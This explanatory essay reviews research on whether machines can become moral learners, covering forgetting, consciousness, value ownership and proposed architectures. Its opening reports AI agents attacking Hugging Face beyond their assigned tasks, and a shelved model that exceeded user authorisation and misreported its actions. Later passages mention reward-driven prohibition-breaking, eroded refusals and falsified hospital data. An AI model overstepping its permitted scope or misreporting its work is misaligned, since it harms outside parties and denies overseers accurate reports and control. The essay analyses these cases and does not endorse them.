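Similar failures have occurred outside imaginary companies. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In September, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done.

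The agents in July evidently knew the limits, but an agent can recognise that something is outside its assignment without judging it wrong. Someone may know that looking up an answer breaks the rules of a crossword and think it hardly matters. Researchers could put the same models in the position of observers, as Reblitz-Richardson did, and ask whether such an attack is wrong. If the models answered yes, the failure would be mainly one of motivation, in Rest's sense, and if they answered no, it would be one of judgement.

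The way developers reward agents may explain much of this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that earns rewards for getting past obstacles may learn from experience to treat a prohibition as another obstacle.

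Engineering mistakes also contributed to the July attack. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. These mistakes help explain how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why they did. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants deeper investigations of the "motives" behind such incidents and of how training and deployment gave rise to them. The incidents are strong evidence that capable agents can behave badly, but so far they reveal little about whether a lack of moral learning was the cause.

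### Learning after release

A child who hears that her joke hurt her brother may tease him more gently later that day. A chatbot told that its joke was hurtful may apologise and change its tone, but its weights usually stay the same, because most companies train and test a model, release it with fixed weights, and then train another.

Companies have good reasons not to let a deployed network keep learning from its users. Millions of people use the same network, so whatever it learned from one of them could affect the rest, and the company's safety tests would no longer apply to the changed version. Users may also teach it badly on purpose. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Complaints are also unreliable to train on, because the user who complains may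 be mistaken.

Even with good targets, new learning can undo old learning. Take the simple unit whose weight for harm has reached 1, so its output for an assault is 1, meaning "wrong". Its trainer now wants it to accept rugby tackles, and adds a second input for sport with a weight of 0. A tackle activates both inputs, so the output is 1 and the target is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight changes by 0.5 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. The weight for harm falls to 0.5 and the weight for sport to −0.5, so the output for a tackle is now 0. But an assault activates only the harm input, so its output has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the trainer set no new target for assaults.

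Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights for old and new cases, and training corrects errors only on the cases it includes. If the trainer had mixed assaults with the tackles, the weight for harm would have returned to 1 and the weight for sport would have settled at −1. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to other numbers lost that ability while learning to add two.

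Large models also forget old knowledge when they learn something new. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all its weights, but by only 11% when they trained just the parts of a special memory layer that the new facts activated unusually strongly. The same year, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on supplied answers, even when both methods performed equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the network already gives, so it tends to find a solution closer to the network's existing behaviour.

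Networks can also lose good moral habits this way. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 chatbot on a standard collection of instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The training examples were harmless, unlike those in emergent misalignment, but they included too little to maintain the chatbot's habit of refusing.

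Researchers have measured both forgetting and some progress in reducing it. But remembering general knowledge after learning new facts is much easier than becoming a better friend after a quarrel. Children also forget things, but learning that rugby allows tackling doesn't usually make them more tolerant of assault.

A deployed model can still adapt without changing its weights. The current conversation affects the activity in its layers, so if a user says that her mother has just died, later answers can take this into account. Some chatbots also save notes and insert them into later conversations, so they can avoid repeating a remark that upset someone months ago.

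A chatbot with saved notes gains mostly a record of its experience, while the weights that determine its skill don't change. The patient known as H.M. had the opposite condition. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over several days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. If Churchland is right that moral knowledge lies largely in trained connections, notes can't fully replace changes to those connections. Notes can supply facts and reminders, but the network still has to interpret them with the prototypes it had at release.

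Learning with others also requires knowing which objections to accept. In 40 of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, a user disputed a true statement without offering new evidence, and in 34 of them OLMo-3 rarely or never conceded. But a model that never conceded anything would pass this test perfectly. A proper test would mix good objections with bad ones, then check weeks later whether the model still acted on the good ones.

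### Does caring require feeling?

Three-year-olds who repair damage they have caused seem to feel guilty. Some philosophers think a being without feelings couldn't be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

In *Moral zombies* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are a kind of moral zombie. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz argues that one can't understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like. In her view, an algorithm could store a list of values and how important each one is, but nothing would matter to it, so it couldn't really value anything and therefore couldn't act for moral reasons.

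Functionalists reply that a mental state matters for the role it plays, not for how it feels. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, accepts that empathy and guilt help people greatly. But he argues that a machine could work out what others want from their behaviour, and give their goals weight for their own sake, without reliving their experiences. Similarly, he says, a program needn't feel nostalgic to translate a line of old French poetry as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?"

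Railton also points out that governments and corporations can make commitments and follow norms without a unified consciousness. This comparison is less convincing, because a corporation's decisions are made by people who can feel ashamed of them.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, gives another argument that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. People are good at telling who is a moral agent, even though they don't know which other beings are conscious, so consciousness can't be one of the conditions. To meet the objection that people do know other people are conscious, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. Another objection is that a concept can have conditions that its users can't check. People could recognise gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, yet having 79 protons is what makes something gold. Being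 conscious might likewise be the hidden condition that makes someone a moral agent, so the question seems to remain open.

Evidence from people slightly favours Véliz. Railton cites research in which psychopaths, who feel little for others, also had problems with attention, self-control and predicting bad outcomes, including for themselves. This suggests that concern for others and sound practical thinking may develop together in people. But the same need not hold for a network, because it doesn't plan with a human brain.

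Researchers can at least test whether a system shows some of the effects of caring. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models therefore tended to try harder for recipients they said they preferred, though nobody had asked them to.

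Persistence of this kind is a small part of caring. A parent who cares about a sick child also notices when she gets worse, changes plans and keeps going even when he has to make sacrifices, whereas a failed payment does a model almost no harm. Better experiments could test for all of these, but a moral zombie would by definition pass every one. The experiments could show whether someone can rely on a machine to look after her father, but not whether the machine would deserve blame for neglecting him. Véliz's argument matters most for the question of blame.

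### Whose values are they?

According to Railton, three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures question and resist an authority's rule if they think it is unfair or too harmful, and they give that as their reason. He thinks artificial agents need a similar ability to question their goals. He considers it dangerous to build highly capable agents with this ability, but more dangerous to build them without it.

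Reblitz-Richardson's experiments included scenarios in which following a written rule about getting approval would harm a person who wasn't present. To give an invented example, a clerk might need a manager's signature to stop a delivery of faulty medicine to a clinic. When OLMo-3 and a small OpenAI model reasoned before acting, they followed the rule more often and protected the person less often. The choices of Meta's Llama model changed much less, and mainly towards contacting whoever could give approval. Deliberation therefore made some models worse at protecting people in these scenarios, although it made models more honest in others.

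This difference from the children Railton describes has been measured only in small models and written scenarios. Following the rule is also not always the worse choice, because a clerk may not know why the rule exists, and an agent that breaks any rule it considers harmful will sometimes be wrong about the harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also disregarded a limit, but they did so to beat a scorer, and nobody was suffering because of the limit.

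Gudmunsen thinks the deeper problem is a lack of autonomy. A moral agent must respond to moral reasons, and its values must also be its own. Someone who refuses to lie only because her father told her not to is deferring to his judgement, even if he is right. Gudmunsen sees most designed systems as similar, because they depend on their designers' moral judgement. No experiment has measured this lack of autonomy, and the argument depends on what counts as owning a value.

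Children's values also come from outside, so the more important difference may be that children can lastingly revise them. A girl who grows up with a rule against playing with the neighbours can meet them, decide the rule is unjust and carry that conclusion into adult life. A language model can write an excellent criticism of a rule in its specification, but the criticism usually leaves its weights unchanged, so it starts the next conversation with the same disposition to follow the rule. If owning a value involves being able to revise it, the lack of continual learning is also an obstacle to ownership.

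A company can give a model permission to disagree in its specification. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, lets Claude act as a conscientious objector and refuse a request it finds unethical, even from Anthropic. A sceptic could say that the model is then only following an instruction to object. But parents also teach children to stand up to unjust authority, and we don't usually think a child who does so is merely obeying her parents. A sound objection that the model's makers hadn't anticipated would be evidence in the model's favour.

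Present models also resemble one another in their values far more than people do. In the dilemmas that Huang and colleagues took from Reddit, the correlation between any two of the ten models' value profiles was at least 0.99, although five models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones. Between pairs of people, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, though some of that variation is noise because each person answered only about a hundred dilemmas. The models learned from overlapping text and went through similar later training, which is a simpler explanation for their similarity than ten independent conclusions. The similarity still doesn't prove that the models' values aren't their own, since people can reach the same conclusion independently.

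### Could a machine be good without growing up?

None of these gaps shows that a machine must develop as a child does to become morally competent. An adult can learn to speak Spanish well from lessons and a grammar book, without a child's years of babbling and overheard conversation. Similarly, a network could learn to judge and act well in a way that no child does. The difference between the two versions of Llama 3.1 is some evidence for this.

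A network with fixed weights could also stay competent for some time. If moral problems changed slowly and its makers replaced it every few months, users might never notice that it wasn't learning. But they would notice in a relationship that lasted longer than one version, such as caring for an elderly person, where much of what matters is particular to that person and the network. Researchers could measure how much of this particular knowledge a good set of notes could provide.

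Development also provides evidence about how someone will behave. People can guess fairly well what an ordinary ten-year-old will do in a situation nobody has tested, because billions of children have gone through roughly similar changes. If she is kind to her friends and honest about broken cups, she probably won't steal from a blind man. The experiments on cheating in schoolchildren showed that this inference is imperfect, but it has a long record of use. Networks have no such record, and their abilities don't develop in the combinations familiar from children. A model can, for example, explain why fraud is wrong better than most adults can and then falsify a hospital's waiting times.

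Each part of a network's moral competence needs its own test, and a good result may not carry over to the next version, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

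## Which research directions have been proposed, and what has come of them?

Most proposals for making machines more like moral learners are older than ChatGPT, and the most ambitious ones have never been built. The most thoroughly tested proposal is fairly modest. An agent in a tiny simulated world learns moral rules by being told what it did wrong and why.

### Learned responses with principles to check them

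LIDA, the model of human cognition that Wallach and Allen adapted with Stan Franklin, shows how a machine might combine learned responses with explicit principles.

LIDA runs a short cycle several times a second, in which it interprets its sensory input, picks out whatever seems most important and chooses an action. Most of these responses are quick and learned. When the system deliberates, one process proposes an action, other processes can raise objections or alternatives, and a timer limits how long this can go on. Suppose a hospital robot carrying blood samples comes across a patient on the floor. The first proposal, based on habit, is to drive round him. A learned aversion to distress and an explicit rule about emergencies can both count against this. The next proposal is to call a nurse, and if no objection comes up before the timer runs out, the robot calls one.

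Franklin's group had already built a related program that found new postings for sailors in the US Navy, so the general design was workable. The moral version was not built, and its design did not specify how the robot would acquire sound objections.

### An agent that learns from reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) suggest one way for an agent that starts without any moral rules to acquire them. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, watches the agent and reports each wrong act by naming the duty it neglected and the reason for that duty.

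In their example, an agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river. People wander about, and some fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in.

Suppose the agent has already learned to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but not which duty matters more. Now one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The program looks for a move that satisfies both rules and finds none, because the rescue requires going forward and the waiting rule forbids it. Without a ranking, it picks a rule at random. If it picks the waiting rule, a filter removes "forward" from the list of moves, and the agent stands still.

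The judge now reports that the agent should have rescued the person in the water, because that person was drowning. The program checks whether it has a rule that links drowning to rescue, and would add one if it didn't. It then ranks this rule above the one the agent acted on. The next time the two conflict, the agent goes to the rescue.

A single correction is enough to teach a ranking, whereas the delta rule usually needs many small ones, and anyone can read the resulting list of rules. But the program then applies the ranking from that one case to every case. If the next drowning person is wearing a life jacket, the judge can't teach the exception unless the programmer has given the agent a label for life jackets. The programmer also has to specify which moves count as a rescue, much as Guarini had to code the motives and outcomes for his networks. If the judge changes its mind about the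 ranking, the program ends up with two rules that each outrank the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent judges to future research, though any group of real people would judge inconsistently.

### What happened on the bridge

The proposal reported no tests, but one of its authors tested the approach in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025). Dargasz built the agent with three separate neural networks. One learned to deliver packages, one to rescue people, and one to spot moves that would push someone off the bridge. The moral rules determined which network was in control. Over 100 episodes, corrections from an automatic judge taught the agent to put rescue first.

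In 1,000 test runs, the agent delivered every package. Someone was in the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued them each time. It pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 runs where its two duties conflicted, and in no others. Sometimes it knocked a person into the river on its way to a rescue and then pulled that person out first, because the rescue network had learned to rescue the nearest person first.

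Dargasz compared it with an agent that had one network, one reward and no rules. The reward was the value of the delivery plus the value of good conduct times a multiplier, which must be large enough that neglecting a duty never earns more than fulfilling it. The size needed depends on the map. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and ends the run, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. An agent next to its destination can earn 1 immediately. If someone is drowning six steps away, going back earns 0.9⁶ (0.53) times the multiplier, plus 0.9¹² (0.28) for delivering the package afterwards. The multiplier must therefore exceed (1 − 0.28)/0.53, or about 1.4. If the person is twelve steps away, it must exceed about 3.3. On the actual map, a multiplier of 0.53 was enough for an agent that always started in the same place, but 3.56 was needed to cover every possible position.

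The agent without rules did better. It made a rescue in all 874 runs where someone fell in, pushed nobody and delivered every package. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the accident would happen, so it went there and waited for the person to fall. The rule-following agent made fewer rescues because it had often finished its delivery before the fall.

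On another map, Dargasz had people fall into the water from a bridge instead of the shore. The agent with rules now made a rescue in 99 of 396 runs (25%), and the agent without them in 61 of 791 (8%). The first agent's rules still gave the right verdict, but its rescue network had learned a route to the old spot and kept sending it there. Training a new rescue network solved the problem. The agent without rules needed a new multiplier and complete retraining. On a larger map, the program that calculates the multiplier had not finished after two hours, while the agent with rules made a rescue in 568 of 577 runs.

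The explicit rules carried over to a new situation, but the learned skill did not. Moral philosophers tend to worry about the rules, but someone who knows she ought to help also needs the skill to get to the right place.

The rules have a serious fault of their own in that they ignore consequences. In a further test, every run began with one person drowning and another blocking the bridge. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the second person in, and the first had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent always rushed ahead, completing 761 of 1,000 rescues and pushing someone in 456 times. If waiting one step would have cleared the bridge, it would have exposed the drowning person to a 10% risk of death and spared the other a nearly even chance of being pushed in. When the risk of drowning rose to 30% per step, the agent still rushed, pushing 450 people in and completing only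 413 rescues.

Dargasz defends the ranking by pointing out that the judge didn't know these probabilities, and that an agent guided by rewards might suddenly change its behaviour when the risk goes from 10% to 11%. This is a fair point about tiny changes, but the difference between 10% and 30% matters morally, and most people would want a rescuer to take it into account. Dargasz accepts that a better version should do so.

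The judge in these tests was a program that already contained the correct ranking, so the agent learned two rules and a priority that its programmer could have written in directly. A harder test would use human judges who notice different things and sometimes disagree. The agent also cannot dispute a judgment, as a child might by saying that the rescue could have waited a second.

### Understanding causes and other minds

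Both agents had learned where to go without learning how people end up in the water. In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling consider whether three ingredients of human thinking could help with this kind of problem: causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, and the ability to learn how to learn, so that earlier tasks make new ones easier. They take these ingredients from a 2017 article by Brenden Lake and colleagues about intelligence in general.

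Lake and colleagues' main example was the video game Frostbite. Networks that beat human players needed hundreds of hours of play, whereas most people play reasonably well within minutes. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, because they understand cause and effect in the game.

In a moral case, an agent might have often given a friend peanut biscuits and seen him smile, so it estimates the act's value at 1. Then it hears that he has developed a peanut allergy. A model-free agent, which stores only the values of actions, doesn't change its estimate in response to this news. If the next biscuit makes him ill, with a value of −1, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 0, and he has to fall ill a second time before it becomes negative. A model-based agent represents the steps from biscuit to peanut to illness, so it can stop offering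 the biscuits before he eats another one.

People seem to use both methods. Burr and Keeling connect them with the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that moral judgement combines quick emotional responses with slower deliberation. A machine that could switch between the two might respond quickly in ordinary cases and still correct its habits in unusual ones. For example, many people feel a strong pull to help someone nearby and almost none to help a stranger on another continent, a habit that deliberation might correct if, as the philosopher Peter Singer has argued, distance is morally irrelevant.

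Burr and Keeling aren't sure how much of this is needed to model moral behaviour, since people also rely on institutions and each other for guidance. A citizen can obey a law because it is the law, without knowing the argument for it, and a dinner guest can tell from the others' faces that a joke was out of place. Burr and Keeling also doubt that a machine should reason as people do, since it might then favour its own group. But a machine that reasoned too differently from us could be inflexible, and people might not be able to follow its explanations.

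Their paper is openly speculative and describes no system. Language models have since weakened its premise that larger networks and more data would not supply the missing ingredients. A current chatbot that is told about the allergy will normally advise against the biscuits, although nobody built a causal model into it. It may not use that knowledge when carrying out a task, since models often act in ways that contradict their stated judgments. There is therefore still some reason to think causal models are needed, but less reason to build them in by hand.

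### Moral gridworlds

The philosopher Julia Haas, who led the 2026 roadmap for evaluating moral competence, thought that moral learning consisted largely of coming to value things. In *Moral Gridworlds* (2020), she proposed a set of simple environments in which agents could learn to do this through reinforcement. A gridworld is a small board of squares on which an agent moves and collects rewards. In the one she described in detail, the agent has to trade off profit against fairness, as people do in a well-known type of behavioural economics experiment.

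The ultimatum game is an experiment of this type. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse very low offers, even though refusing loses them money. Suppose an agent plays against people who always accept $5 but refuse $2 half the time. It earns an average of $4 (0.5 × $8) by offering $2, and $5 by offering $5. It will learn to divide the money equally even if it is rewarded only for profit.

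A researcher could test whether an agent had come to value fairness by removing the other player's right to refuse its offers. The agent would soon keep all the money if it had learned only what earns rewards. Continued sharing would mean it had acquired something closer to a value, at least until further rewards for keeping the money gradually removed it.

Haas called her article a theoretical proposal. The experiments by Tennant and colleagues and by Rosen and colleagues come closest to testing it. They support her view that reinforcement can produce moral preferences, although the designers chose those preferences in advance.

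### Robots with needs of their own

Points matter to a simulated agent only through their effect on its training. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting instead with a robot for which some things are already good or bad. The robot would have a simple "physiology", with simulated hormones and quantities it must keep within limits. It would build on this to develop moral values by interacting with people, as a child does, but faster.

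Their main example is a robot that sees one agent hit another, hears the victim cry out, and works out from the movements who caused it. The victim's reaction then lowers the value the robot assigns to hitting, just as it would if the robot had done the hitting itself. The robot may also come to expect trouble from the attacker and step in sooner next time. To do this well, it needs a model of what each agent is trying to achieve, since the same shove can help or hurt someone.

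The robot's feeling after an event is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If it expects a telling-off worth −0.8 but gets a mild remark worth −0.1, the result is −0.1 − (−0.8) = 0.7, which is relief. In this model, shame is the expectation of blame or ridicule from others, and pride is the expectation of praise.

A blow to another agent doesn't drain the robot's battery, so it's not obvious why the victim's cry should count as bad for the robot. Balkenius and colleagues propose that the robot could use its model of itself to predict how the victim feels, then reproduce that reaction in its own emotional system. As with Railton's account of empathy, predicting a feeling isn't the same as sharing it, so the robot's designers would have to build in the second step.

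Watching others can also teach the wrong lesson. Balkenius and colleagues cite Albert Bandura's 1961 experiment, in which young children who had seen an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves, although the doll showed no distress. They recognise that a robot might respond to seeing a beating by valuing the victim less, and that it would pick up the faults of the people around it. They also cite the 2007 hill experiment with babies, whose result the 37-laboratory study later failed to reproduce.

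The robot could learn from a cry of pain that hitting is bad, but it could hardly learn the same way that flying the flag upside down is a terrible insult in its town. Balkenius and colleagues say that a first version couldn't be expected to handle such symbols, and that language would help. This was a large gap in 2016. Today it would be easy to give the robot a language model, but its knowledge of flags would then come from text rather than from the bodily experience the proposal depends on.

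The paper describes seven abilities that a moral robot would need. Engineers have built many of the parts, including programs that read facial expressions and robots with simulated hormones, but the paper describes no robot that combines all seven abilities. Its claim that such a robot would feel guilt is much harder to test than its claim that the robot would stop hitting people. Véliz would say that a moral zombie could have simulated hormones too.

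### Learning virtues

An agent that learns the value of each action separately does not develop character traits that apply across situations. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) gives each virtue its own network. Another network classifies the agent's situation and passes it to the relevant virtue network. If someone is in danger, for example, the courage network assesses the risk and outputs whether to attempt a rescue. A further network identifies the outcome, and the agent's overall goal determines whether that outcome strengthens or weakens the response. This goal has the role that flourishing has in Aristotle's ethics. A nursing home robot and a self-driving car could have different goals, and so would develop different virtues.

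Virtues can conflict. A resident with dementia might ask the robot when her husband is coming, though he died years ago. Honesty and compassion seem to require different answers. Stenseke suggests that the robot could act on the stronger virtue, the designer could rank the virtues, or the first network could learn from labelled examples which virtue applies in each situation. He doesn't regard the problem as serious. But with fixed strengths of 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for compassion, the robot would give the same painful answer every time she asked. Learning from labelled examples is more promising, though it leaves the most difficult judgement to whoever supplies the labels.

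Other researchers have suggested that machines should learn virtue by imitating admirable people. The designer then doesn't have to define a goal, but somebody must still decide whom to admire. One formal model defined admiration as approval of acts with good consequences, and Stenseke objects that this makes consequences, not virtue, the standard. Imitation also copies only behaviour. He prefers to give the agent a goal and let it discover which traits serve that goal, though he deliberately leaves open what the goal should be.

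His later simulation of agents crossing bridges between islands tested only a simple version of this design. It routed each kind of request to a fixed virtue, so the agents never had to recognise what a situation called for.

### Raising machines among people

Each of these designs needs a source of moral content, and the obvious one is the people around the machine. In *Raising Good Robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini compares creating moral machines to raising children and asks whether a machine's morality should resemble ours. If moral truths are the same for every rational being, a very intelligent machine might discover some that we have missed, and we might find them appalling. If morality grows out of human nature and societies, a machine should learn ours. But ours developed among creatures who grow old, have one body each and depend on their parents, and it may not suit a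 being that can copy itself. Parents face a milder form of this problem, because they teach their children values that the children may later revise.

Balkenius and colleagues favor resemblance for a practical reason, that people would find such machines easier to live with. They also expect robots with different upbringings to acquire different moral values, and suggest comparing them in scenes like the one with the two agents. Nobody knows how much of this variety would be good. A company that raises one robot badly and copies it has a much larger problem than a society with a few badly brought-up children, which can cope. Tay's single day on Twitter was a crude example of a machine learning from a community that didn't care about the machine's interests or anyone else's.

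No one has raised a language model in a community, but some researchers have changed what models learn early in training. In 2025 Pratyush Maini and colleagues filtered and rewrote harmful text in the training data from the start, instead of only correcting the model afterwards. They also added what they called moral education, material explaining why some requests are harmful. In standard safety tests, attempts to get harmful answers from their model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model with ordinary early training. In early 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The usual later training made this difference smaller but didn't remove it.

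Both results fit Churchland's view that early examples have a lasting effect. But they concern which material a model learns from, and a developmental theory is also about the order in which it learns that material. Guarini's networks learned better when they judged unfinished cases before complete ones. Ordering helped less in the 2023 BabyLM competition, which invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. Many entrants arranged the text from easy to hard, and most of them gained little. The competition tested language, not morality, so the results could be different for moral learning. To find out, researchers would have to train several models on the same moral material in different orders and compare how they handled new cases.

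### How far each idea has got

| Proposal | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| LIDA as a moral agent | A design based on a working model of cognition |
| Rules learned from a judge's reasons | An agent tested in small simulated worlds, with an automatic judge |
| Causal models and an understanding of minds | A speculative argument, with no system |
| Moral gridworlds | A theoretical proposal, and similar experiments by others |
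| Morality based on a robot's needs | An outline, with some of the parts built separately |
| A network for each virtue | A simulation of a much simpler version |
| Raising machines in a community | A philosophical essay, and experiments on early training text |

The proposals with the best evidence are those that leave the least for the learner to work out. In Dargasz's tests, a program signaled to the agent when someone was drowning, and in Stenseke's simulation the virtue relevant to each request was set in advance. Language models might now supply this kind of information, because they are good at identifying what matters in a described case. For instance, a language model could report to an agent like Dargasz's that the swimmer has a life jacket, so that a judge could mention it when correcting the agent. The agent would still need practice at rescuing people and a reason to care whether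 they drown.
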